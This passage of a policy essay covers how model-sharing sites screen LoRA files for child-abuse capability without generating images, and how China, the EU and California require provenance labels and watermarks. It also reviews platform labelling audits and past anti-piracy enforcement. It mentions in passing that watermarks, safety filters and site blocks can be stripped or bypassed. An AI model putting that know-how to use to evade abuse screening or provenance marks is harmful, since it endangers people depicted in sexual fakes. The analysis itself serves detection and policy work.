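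An uploader has little control over a file once other people have downloaded it, as the history of Stable Diffusion shows. The new terms are useful mainly because they give Hugging Face clear grounds for deleting a model and make the company answerable for failing to delete one. They do not cover sexual fakes of adults, so they would not have required the removal of the 5,000 celebrity models.

Britain got a very different result when the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom, saying it could not take on the cost and legal risk of complying. The block covers the whole site, including models for drawing landscapes, but British users can get round it with a VPN or go to one of the mirrors. Blocking British visitors is a form of compliance, but it leaves Ofcom, the regulator, with no influence over what Civitai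 hosts for everyone else.

No regulator is known to have fined a model-sharing site as of early December 2026. England's new offences of supplying a generator depend on what its maker intended, and California's duties on hosts, which start in 2027, concern labels.

### Checking a file without making a picture

A host can usually learn what a model does by running it. But generating CSAM can be a crime even in a test, so a host has to judge whether a model can produce it without generating anything.

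Most hosts start by checking a model's description. Civitai used to match text against patterns covering 18,000 concepts, and *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) explains that each new problem took days of engineering work. The company now uses AI classifiers whose rules staff can change in hours. It has also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made to generate child abuse images, which shows that some offenders describe their files openly.

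Many model files carry little information about how they were trained. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), by Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined 63,288 add-on files on one large site. Only 21 per cent contained a detailed training record, and 45 per cent recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Keyword searches, on the other hand, can return too many models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms linked to abuse, but the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which many harmless models also use.

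A better approach is to measure what an add-on does to the base model. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a method called Gaussian probing, which works as follows:

1. The host loads the add-on into its base model.
2. It feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
3. It records the activity in chosen internal layers at each step of the process that would normally turn noise into a picture, and stops before any picture appears.
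4. It averages these records over many samples of noise.
5. A classifier trained on known files compares the average with those of harmless, adult and abusive add-ons.

In symbols, the record for an add-on Δ is:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) × Σⱼ [(1/T) × Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)]

Each ν is a sample of noise, m is the number of samples, T is the number of steps, and H is the internal activity at one step. Organisations with legal authority to hold abusive add-ons kept them throughout, and the researchers never handled the underlying images. The classifier caught every abusive add-on. The fourth column below, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest true miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 per cent of the time.

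| Base model | Abusive add-ons tested | Caught | Miss rate the result can't rule out | Harmless add-ons wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.21% |

The last column matters more than it seems, because abusive files are rare among uploads. If b is the share of uploads that are abusive, s the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of other files that it flags by mistake, then:

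Share of alerts that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a site receives 100,000 add-ons, 100 of them abusive, and the screen catches all 100. If f is 1 per cent, staff get 1,099 alerts, of which about 9 per cent are correct. At the FLUX rate, they get about 4,300, of which 2 per cent are correct. Staff would have to check each alert by looking at the uploader's other files, the training captions and any complaints, because they can't settle it by generating a picture. That is manageable for a thousand files, and still much better than waiting for somebody to report the abusive add-ons.

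Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the method still worked against one form of deliberate disguise, but they don't claim it would work against others. The method looks for files trained directly on abusive material, so it can miss a harmful combination of two individually harmless files.

Africa and colleagues examine an add-on's weights without running the model. They use linear algebra to extract the main direction in which each of the add-on's changes to the model's weights pushes the output. The team trained add-ons on ordinary faces and tested whether a classifier could use these directions to tell if the faces belonged to children, youths or adults. The classifier scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, and it made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons about unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. But none of the test files combined children with sexual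 content, so nobody yet knows how well the method finds the files it is meant for. The team also found two moderately effective ways to evade it and withheld the details.

Once a host has identified a bad file, it can recognise exact copies by computing a fingerprint of the file, which takes little computation and makes false matches practically impossible. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, however, and Mai and colleagues report that methods for recognising altered models are still unreliable. But exact matching would probably have caught many of the files that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, because the archivists wanted to preserve them unchanged. Civitai would have had to share a list of the files it had deleted, and Hugging Face would have had to agree to refuse them. Social networks already do something similar for images through StopNCII.

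### A model of one private person

Screening methods of this kind detect categories of content, such as child abuse or pornography. An add-on that reproduces one private woman's likeness belongs to no suspicious category, since people train similar files on their own faces or on a partner who has agreed. Civitai's system for detecting celebrities can't help if it has no picture of her, and a moderator in another country won't recognise her name in the title.

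The victim could complain if she learned that the file existed. The host would then have to check that the file imitates her without generating another intimate picture of her. Mai and colleagues point to research that partly reconstructs a person's training images from an add-on's weights. With such a method, a host might one day compare a photograph from the victim with the file, but no one has shown that this is accurate enough to use.

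A rule against all models of real people, like Civitai's, is easier to apply because moderators need only decide whether the file shows a real person, without knowing who she is or what the uploader wanted. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a softer version, in which the uploader has to prove consent before the site will host the file. Civitai said in 2025 that it was working on consent checks with other companies.

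Either rule would protect celebrities much better than anyone else. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, the sexual models that users shared overwhelmingly depicted famous women, but requests for fakes of ordinary people outnumbered those for celebrities by nearly three to one. Those who made fakes of ordinary people presumably used photographs sent with the requests and general models that can generate sexual or nude content. Wan, Alibaba's open video model, can animate a single photograph, and it produced 66.5 per cent of the videos. To hinder the people making these fakes, a site would have to remove general sexual models, which many adults use lawfully and which Civitai's main site still offers.

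Sites can sometimes learn of a harmful model before anyone makes it. Civitai has let users post "bounties", rewards for whoever makes the model they want, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of them were for LoRAs. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one was for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. Civitai could have seen that request and refused it. But a man who has 20 photographs of a colleague and a good enough graphics card can train such a model himself, without any site receiving a copy.

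## Compulsory labels: China, the European Union and California

Even when someone trains their own image model, other people can examine the pictures they post. Many governments now require AI-made pictures to carry information about their origin, known as provenance. *The Rise of AI Transparency Laws* (2026), a tracker from a company that sells AI-detection software, counted 123 binding instruments on AI transparency worldwide by July 2026. China's rules have applied since September 2025, and those of the EU and California since August 2026.

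All three sets of rules mainly target deception, such as invented war footage or a cloned voice asking for money. They do much less for a woman shown in a sexual fake, who suffers even if everyone knows the picture is false. A mark helps her mainly if it helps the police prove who made the picture.

### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is a logo or a phrase such as "AI-generated". The generator can draw it into the picture, or a platform can show it beside a post. Anyone can read it, but it is easy to remove. Cropping cuts off a logo in the corner, and an editing tool can paint over one elsewhere. A platform's label is not part of the file, so it is lost when someone copies the picture to another site.

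Signed metadata is information stored in the same file as the picture but apart from the pixels. The best-known version is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It works like this:

1. The generator, camera or editing program writes a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it, what edits followed and whether AI was involved.
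2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret key, and a certificate shows which company the key belongs to.
4. A reader, such as C2PA's free checking website, verifies the signature and calculates the hash again. If anyone has changed the picture or the statements, the check fails.

This hash differs from the fingerprints that StopNCII uses to find copies, because altering a single pixel changes it completely.

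The signature makes Content Credentials hard to forge, but they are lost when someone copies only the pixels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out that a screenshot is enough to remove them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that re-encoding the file and most ways of uploading it also strip them. A valid signature shows only who vouches for the statements in the credentials, and according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), it does not establish that the content is factually accurate.

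An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe two ways to add one to an image. Software can adjust the finished picture, or it can plant a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. In a common design, a detector reads a string of bits from the picture and counts how many agree with the string it expects. If an unmarked picture yields bits that behave like coin tosses, the chance that at least m of k bits agree by accident is:

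P(false match) = [C(k, m) + C(k, m + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits from k. For a 48-bit mark and a threshold of 41, the chance that an unmarked image passes is about one in three million. The detector can tolerate seven damaged bits, which lets the mark survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that fairly simple processing can remove, degrade or forge these signals. Someone who can forge the mark can put it on a genuine photograph and then dismiss the photograph as AI-made.

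### Marks in open models

Stable Diffusion's original example program generated a picture and then called separate code to watermark it. A user could delete that call or run the weights in another program that never made it, much as users removed the safety filter. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes the general problem for language models. On a hosted service, the company controls how the model produces its output, but anyone running the weights themselves controls that process and can leave out any extra step.

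Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested five popular open image models, including three versions of Stable Diffusion and one of FLUX, through the demonstration tools on Hugging Face. They detected no mark in any of the pictures, although the companies behind these models use watermarking code in at least some of their own products.

The alternative is to train the mark into the weights, so that ordinary use of the model produces marked output. An early method for images, Stable Signature, retrains the component that turns the model's internal result into pixels. Mai and colleagues list a 2024 paper, subtitled "Removing image watermark from diffusion models", among the conflicting research on whether such marks last. If an unmarked copy of the retrained component is public, a user may be able to swap it in and avoid the mark without training anything.

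Most of the recent research concerns text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) set out four ordinary changes that a mark must survive: storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning it. *OpenStamp* (2026) fine-tuned marked versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. All four marks tested weakened, but its own remained easier to detect than the three rivals. Ordinary fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions better could leave a mark strong in general text but weak in the model's answers to instructions.

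Merging is a particular risk to watermarks because hobbyists like to blend models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging in open language models. It also tests repeated merges with several fine-tuned models, whereas earlier work had only merged the watermarked model with its unmarked original.

Results for images are more encouraging but narrower. *LoRAGuard* (2025) put a mark into an add-on file for Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the file on about ten pictures. The mark survived the fine-tuning. It also survived the deletion of many of the file's smallest weights, even though the deletion visibly damaged the pictures. But the mark lets an add-on's owner check whether somebody is using it and does not label every picture. Someone who makes an add-on to generate pictures of a colleague also has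 no reason to include such a mark.

*Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) compared four methods of watermarking training pictures so that the output of a model fine-tuned on them shows that it was trained on them. One method was more than 90 per cent accurate with two ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its accuracy fell substantially when the fine-tuning also changed the component that processes the prompt. A woman could in principle watermark her photographs before posting them and later test a suspect model for the watermark, but only if she had marked them before the model's maker copied them.

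A mark in the weights is harder to lose than one added by separate code, but no method yet withstands deliberate attempts to remove it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig still favour marks at the model stage, because a few developers supply most of the generators they examined and misusers would have to remove a mark instead of just not adding one. That would probably catch careless users, but a careful one can use any of the older public models, which never had a mark in their weights.

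### China's rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They put duties on three groups.

In China, companies that offer a generator to the public must attach a visible label to content that could mislead people and put a hidden label in the metadata of every file. The hidden label names the provider and gives the item a reference number. Under the accompanying national standard, the height of the text in a picture's visible label must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the picture's shorter side. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the customer asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a record of the customer for at least six months.

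Platforms must check the metadata of what people upload. If they find a hidden label, they tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If they find no label but the uploader declares the item AI-made, they describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the item as suspected AI-generated content.

People who post AI-made content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

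For open models, the duty that matters is the one on people who post. Someone who runs a model at home offers no service to the public, so he has to label what he makes only if he posts it, whatever software he used. To enforce this against someone who posts a picture without a label, the platform or the police must first establish that it is AI-made, with no mark to help them.

In June 2025, before the Measures applied, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported results from the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI, which included preparing companies for labelling. It had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed about 960,000 items and acted against about 3,700 accounts. According to press reports in February 2026, a later round aimed at AI content posted without a label covered roughly 13,000 accounts and 540,000 items.

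That is about 40 items per account, which suggests that the authorities mostly caught people who post in bulk. Both sets of figures show that the authorities are active, but neither includes an estimate of how much unlabelled content stayed up, so they don't show how likely a person is to be caught. They also don't separate material made with open models from material whose makers removed a Chinese app's marks.

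### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU divides the duty between providers and deployers. Providers, who market an AI system under their own name, must mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, using methods that are robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Deployers, who use a system professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

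The EU amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, changed the labelling rules less than many expected. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that they gave extra time only to providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026, who had until 2 December to start marking. Newer generators had to comply from 2 August, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) also reports, and the disclosure duty for deepfakes began the same day.

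The Act's exemption for personal activity also applies here. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) observe in *Drowning in AI Slop* that this could excuse a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media.

Article 50 covers open-source systems, as the nudification ban does, but not bare models. A company that releases an open image generator as a file of weights therefore has no duty to mark the images, but a small website that builds on the file does. The duty may be hard to enforce against that website. Of the 40 services that Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found through web searches and Apple's app store, three had a provider in an EU country.

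Neither of the EU's main laws directly requires platforms to label content. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure the largest platforms may take to reduce systemic risks.

### California's three statutes

The California Legislature passed SB 942 in 2024 and has changed it twice. AB 853 (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) postponed the law's start to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. SB 1000 rewrote the central provisions with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, less than two months after they began to apply, so summaries from August are out of date.

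Under SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), the law no longer applies only to generators with more than a million monthly users, but to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generator that the public can use in California. As far as technically feasible, that person must put a hidden mark in every picture, video or audio file, giving the maker's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. The mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and the maker must offer a free tool for checking it.

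SB 1000 dropped the earlier duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author worried that visible labels lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, 2026).

SB 942 originally required a company to revoke the licence of any customer it knew had disabled the marking. Now, within 72 hours of discovering that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law, the company must either end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to report that it has restored the marking or stopped using the system. If it doesn't, the company must tell the state's attorney general. Under SB 1000, companies also need not monitor their licensees.

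This may work between two businesses. A person who downloads an open model is arguably a licensee too, but the developer doesn't know who that person is and has no duty to find out.

AB 853's further duties start on 1 January 2027 for large platforms and sites that host generators, and on 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for standard provenance data and show people what they find. Device makers will have to offer an option to embed a hidden mark in genuine recordings, according to GovBuddy's summary.

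The duty on hosts comes closest to addressing local use. AB 853 forbids a site from knowingly offering a generator that does not mark its output, and SB 1000 defines such sites as those from which Californians can download a system's code or weights. California thus seems to treat a file of weights as a system, while the EU does not. Read literally, the rule could require Hugging Face to stop offering Californians thousands of older image models, because a mark added by separate code is not in the weights. However, the word "knowingly" leaves much room for interpretation, and people could still get the files from mirrors and torrents.

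State authorities enforce the Act, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

| Who | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offering a generator | Visible and hidden labels | Machine-readable mark | Hidden mark and checking tool |
| Professional user | Declares AI content when posting | Discloses deepfakes | No general duty |
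| Private person who posts | Declares AI content | Exempt | No duty |
| Large platform | Checks files and labels posts | Must reduce systemic risks | Shows provenance data, from 2027 |
| Model-sharing site | No specific duty | None for hosting files alone | No unmarked generators, from 2027 |
| Camera maker | None | None | Optional mark, from 2028 |
| Person who generates at home and posts nothing | None | None | None |

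### Who marks, and who shows the marks

Before any of these duties applied in the West, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in pictures from 19 of them (38 per cent). Among companies that built and ran their own model, eight out of ten marked their pictures this way. Most of the marks were plain or signed metadata, and only eight generators used an invisible watermark. Nine put a visible label on their pictures, but five of those let users switch it off or pay to remove it, so only four (8 per cent) labelled every user's pictures.

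Platforms can only show what they recognise. Three tests have uploaded AI-made files and counted the labels.

Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* describes the first of three tests of whether platforms label AI content, in October 2025. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a repeat test in March 2026 with files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from ten generators on four platforms, but only the eight videos went on YouTube.

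| Test | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| March 2026 | More than 200 files posted to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| September 2026 | 59 posts on four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41%; overall 61% |

The tests used different generators, so Instagram's rise from 14 to 82 per cent is partly due to the change in sample. Instagram probably did improve, since new legal duties were introduced between the tests. But these were easy cases. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had a detectable mark that nobody had tried to remove, and platforms still missed many of them.

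One reason is that companies use different metadata fields. IPTC, which maintains a common photo-metadata standard, responded to the March test in *AI disclosure on social media*. It reported that Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because those three weren't reading the field where Meta recorded the origin.

Platforms also destroy marks. In a 2025 Washington Post test, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an uploaded video. In the September 2026 audit, most of the original signals were gone when the audit's own posts were downloaded, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived. This is expected, because both companies put watermarks in the pixels. When someone saves a labelled picture from one platform and posts it on another, the file will often have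 no readable metadata.

The audit also examined 400 posts by ordinary users, found through keywords such as "flood" and "war". Researchers identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share with a label could be anywhere from about 19 to 47 per cent. The posts date from before the end of the grace period for older generators, so they are weak evidence of whether the EU's law works, but they show what viewers encountered in August 2026. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

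Detection tools also lagged behind the rules. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published in August 2026 with the human rights group WITNESS, looked at 13 large providers. Seven had no dedicated public tool, and only one of the others had a tool that identified every image from its own generator.

### What a missing label shows

A label that a platform bases on a generator's own mark is good evidence that a picture is AI-made, but the lack of a label is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, 300 of them AI-made, and 200 of those 300 came from generators that mark their output. If the platform recognises 60 per cent of the marks and labels two photographs by mistake, it labels 122 pictures, of which 120 are AI-made. Of the 878 pictures without a label, 180 are AI-made.

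| | Labelled | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Photographs | 2 | 698 | 700 |

Of the 122 labelled pictures, 98 per cent are AI-made. Of the 878 others, 180 are, or about 21 per cent. Somebody who knew nothing about labels would have put the chance at 30 per cent, so looking for a label and not finding one has told her rather little. If the platform recognised every mark, the figure would fall only to 12.5 per cent, because of the generators that never mark. In general:

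Odds that an unlabelled picture is AI-made = odds beforehand × (1 − m) / (1 − f)

Here m is the share of AI pictures that end up with a label, and f is the share of photographs labeled by mistake.

The share of fakes that carry a label, m, is lowest for sexual fakes, which matter most to this subject. People make them with open models or on sites whose operators don't want to advertise what they do. If m is 0.05 and half of the intimate pictures reported to a platform are fakes, the chance that an unlabelled one is a fake falls only from 50 per cent to 48.7 per cent, so a moderator should ignore the missing label.

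Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite studies in which labelling some AI content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label. Wide but incomplete labelling could therefore help people who evade it.

California's rule for cameras is meant to address this problem by marking genuine pictures instead. Suppose half of the photographs in the example had a camera's signature. The pictures with no mark of either kind would then be 180 fakes and 349 photographs, so 34 per cent would be AI-made. A missing mark would be a slight reason to suspect a picture, and this would affect everyone with an older phone and anyone whose pictures had passed through a platform that strips metadata.

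### Marks as evidence

A mark could help a prosecutor with attribution and proof. Mai and colleagues see watermarks as one way to tell making a picture from keeping it. If a man says he found his pictures on a forum, but they carry the watermark of a model on his computer, that would count against him.

How much the mark helps depends on how common the model is. Suppose the chance of finding that model's mark is 0.9 if the suspect made the pictures, and 0.3 if he got them from a forum where 30 per cent of pictures come from the same model. The mark is then three times as likely if he is guilty, and someone who began with even odds should now be 75 per cent confident that he made them, which is far short of the criminal standard. If only 1 per cent of the forum's pictures came from that model, the mark would be 90 times as likely, and confidence would be about 99 per cent. Offenders also use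 popular models, so the mark will often be weak evidence.

Every downloaded copy of a model adds the same watermark of this kind, so it can't show who made a picture. The hidden mark that California requires also includes a unique identifier and the time of creation. On a hosted service, the identifier could be much stronger evidence, because the company can record which account made each picture and hand over that record in response to a warrant. China's rule on keeping customer records has a similar use. The time of creation may also matter, since the English offence of creating such a picture began only on 6 February 2026.

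A generator running on a laptop can still write an identifier and a time into the file. But no company holds a list linking the identifier to a person, and the time comes from the laptop's own clock. The user can also turn the marking off. Chinese law forbids maliciously removing a label, but a prosecutor who can show that the user removed one probably already has the user's computer, including the prompts and source photographs, which are stronger evidence.

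A visible label might help a defendant in the United States. The federal forgery offence covers only convincing fakes, so someone who posts a sexual fake of his former girlfriend with "AI-generated" printed across the bottom could argue that nobody would take it for real. No court is known to have ruled on this. A legislature that wants to require labels and punish sexual fakes should state in the offence that a label is no defence.

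## Earlier attempts: music file sharing, spam and caller ID

Governments and companies tried to control what people did on their own computers long before image generators existed. In the 2000s American record companies sued people who shared music, and France later sent warnings to file sharers. Brand owners pursued spammers through the banks that handled the spammers' sales. More recently, American telephone companies have begun to sign calls to show whether a caller's number is genuine, much as Content Credentials sign pictures.

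### Suing people who shared music

Millions of people once copied music through peer-to-peer (P2P) programs, which pass files directly between users' computers. The record companies first sued the firms behind the programs. Napster, the best known, shut down, but new networks replaced it, and some had no company behind them. In September 2003 the companies' trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced suits against 261 users.

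EFF's *RIAA v. The People* (2008), a history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the suits, describes how the companies found people:

1. Investigators ran the same software as everyone else and searched for songs that the companies owned.
2. They recorded the internet (IP) address of each computer that offered those songs.
3. The companies used a subpoena to make the internet provider name the customer behind the address.
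4. They offered the customer a settlement and sued anyone who refused.

At first the RIAA used a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to demand users' names without going to a judge. A federal appeals court ruled in December 2003 that the provision did not cover files on users' own computers. After that, the companies had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" before asking the court for a subpoena.

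In five years the record companies sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people. Most of those they sued paid between $3,000 and $11,000, and ABA Journal's *Breaking Up Downloading* reports that the RIAA put the average at $4,000. An IP address identifies only the person who pays for the connection, so some defendants had shared nothing. The companies accused a grandmother of using a program that did not run on her Macintosh, and sued a woman who had died months earlier.

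The Pew Research Center estimated in early 2004 that more than 20 million Americans were using peer-to-peer software. If the number had stayed at 20 million, the 30,000 people targeted over the five years would have been 0.15 per cent of users. At $4,000 per target, the expected cost was $6 per user. The companies pursued only people who offered files to others, so the risk was higher for those people and almost zero for people who only downloaded.

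### What the suits achieved

Network measurements suggest that file sharing grew despite the suits. According to EFF, the monitoring firm Big Champagne found that P2P traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. By 2007 an average of 9.35 million people were using the networks at any one time. Pew's first survey had suggested that the suits worked, since the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 per cent in March 2003 to 14 per cent by the end of the year. But people who had read about the suits had a reason to lie, as Pew's researchers acknowledged.

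Traffic might have grown even faster without the suits. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2006 study that found the suits affected people who shared many files much more than people who shared few. Legal threats can therefore reduce how much the largest sharers supply while still leaving plenty to download.

Teaching people the law did not do much to stop file sharing either. In a 2004 survey, 88 per cent of American children aged 8 to 18 believed that P2P downloading was illegal, but 56 per cent still downloaded music. They worried more about computer viruses than about a lawsuit. If Korean teenagers stopped sharing sexual fakes because the arrests taught them the law, they responded very differently from these children, perhaps because an arrest is more frightening than a record company's letter.

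Some users avoided detection by downloading without sharing, joining private networks or copying one another's CDs. In October 2008 the RIAA still called the lawsuits a strong deterrent, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). EFF lawyer Fred von Lohmann replied that they had surely deterred some people but that P2P use had grown throughout.

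Two months later the RIAA said it would stop bringing new suits and seek agreements with internet providers instead. It argued that the suits had made the public aware of the law, but they had also become expensive and unpopular. A Sony executive had called them a "money pit", and EMI had threatened to cut its funding for the industry's international trade body. In 2013 five large internet providers began sending customers up to six warnings under a voluntary scheme, which ended in January 2017.

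The method depended on step 2. In a peer-to-peer (P2P) network, each computer has to announce which files it offers and at what address, so anyone can collect that evidence without a warrant. A laptop can run an image model without announcing anything. Someone who fetches the model through BitTorrent does expose an address, but downloading a general image model is lawful in most countries, so the address proves little.

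The suits are a better guide to the posting of sexual fakes. Threats against uploaders led some music fans to stop sharing their files, which did little for the record companies because the same people kept downloading. If threats had that effect on makers of sexual fakes, fewer victims would have to live with other people seeing the pictures.

### France's three warnings

A French law of 2009, known as Hadopi after the agency it created, replaced lawsuits with a cheaper process. Copyright owners monitored P2P networks and sent the agency the IP addresses they found. The agency emailed the internet customer a first warning and sent a second by registered post. After a third breach within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the customer's internet access for up to a month.

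From October 2010 to 2013 the agency sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings, according to Arnold and colleagues. By December 2013 the third warnings had led to 54 court cases, about one for every 44,000 first warnings.

Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, found that the law raised French music sales. They obtained weekly iTunes sales from the four largest record companies for July 2008 to May 2011 and compared France with Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain. In simplified form, their model is:

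ln(sales) = country's usual level + β₁ × after + β₂ × (after × France)

Here "after" is 1 from the end of March 2009, when the French public began to hear about the law, and 0 before. β₁ is the rise common to all six countries, and β₂ is the extra rise in France. They estimated β₂ at 0.203, which means that French sales were e^0.203 − 1, or 22.5 per cent, higher than they would otherwise have been. When they allowed each country its own trend, the estimate was about 25 per cent.

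The increase was 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, 17 per cent for rock and pop, and 7 per cent for genres such as classical and jazz. One would expect this pattern if pirates had become customers, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that the effect was the same across genres.

The timing is odd for a deterrent, because sales rose in spring 2009, while parliament was still debating the law and about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin proposed the iPhone's popularity as another cause. French iTunes sales followed Google searches for "iPhone" much more closely than searches for "HADOPI", as Techdirt's *Does The 'Three Strikes' Approach Work, In Any Sense?* (2013) reports. Danaher and colleagues reply that ownership of Apple devices grew about as fast in France as in the other countries on average, and that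 Spain, where it grew fastest, had no significant rise in sales. They also disclose that the record industry's international body paid Danaher to present the results.

Arnold and colleagues surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012 and found that 22 per cent downloaded illegally through P2P networks and 30 per cent through channels that the agency did not monitor, such as file-hosting sites. Of the P2P users, 16.4 per cent had received a warning. Respondents put the chance of detection at 36 per cent on average.

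The survey did not find that a higher perceived chance of detection deterred people from piracy. In a simple comparison, a ten-point rise in the perceived chance went with a one-point fall in P2P use. But experience of piracy also shapes how people see the risk, so the researchers used something that changed the perceived risk without otherwise affecting piracy, the mistaken belief that the agency monitored files swapped on USB sticks and hard drives. With this correction, the perceived chance of detection had no significant effect on whether people used P2P networks or how often. The corrected estimate is less precise, so a modest effect remains possible.

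Their theoretical model suggests a reason. Since the first warning carries no penalty, someone who has not yet received one loses nothing by starting to download, however likely detection is. The risk of detection should only lead him to download less, to delay the warning.

Evidence from cinemas is weaker still. McKenzie (2017), in *Graduated response policies to digital piracy*, found no compelling evidence that such laws raised box office revenue in any of six countries. His data covered 6,083 films released between 2005 and 2013, with ten other countries for comparison, according to the news site TorrentFreak. Bellégo and De Nijs (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Anti-Piracy Laws on Markets with Asymmetric Piracy*, found that Hadopi raised American films' share of French cinema admissions by 9 per cent at the expense of other films, but did not raise total admissions by a statistically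 significant amount. Pirate copies of the median American film appeared 11 days before it opened in France, while those of the median French film appeared 168 days after it opened. The law apparently led some people to pay for American films they would otherwise have pirated and to see fewer French ones.

Hadopi probably increased music sales, but the evidence does not show that fear of detection caused the increase. People may have responded to months of public argument about piracy, or learned from it that legal shops existed. A ban on sexual fakes could have a similar effect through publicity, even if the police can't detect private use. Hadopi's warnings have no equivalent for local models, because they depended on the agency being able to see file sharers' IP addresses.

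### Closing and blocking pirate sites

In January 2012 the US authorities shut down Megaupload, a site that stored pirated files on its own servers, where Hadopi could not detect users' downloads. Bellégo and De Nijs summarise two studies of the effects. One found that film companies' digital revenue rose by about 7 per cent. The other found that the closure helped the biggest films at the box office but hurt some films with small audiences, possibly because pirates had recommended them to friends. When Germany closed a large illegal streaming site, legal sales did not rise, because viewers moved to other illegal sites.

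British courts instead order internet providers to block pirate sites. Danaher, Smith and colleagues studied three rounds of blocks by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in May 2012 barely reduced piracy, because users found copies of it, went to other pirate sites or hid their location with a VPN. Blocking 19 sites at once in late 2013 reduced piracy overall and raised visits to paid streaming services by about 12 per cent. Blocking 53 sites in 2014 also worked.

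A simple model shows why the number of sites matters so much. Suppose there are n pirate sites, each user knows k of them, chosen at random, and the authorities block b. The share of users who lose every site they know is:

Share with nowhere to go = C(b, k) / C(n, k)

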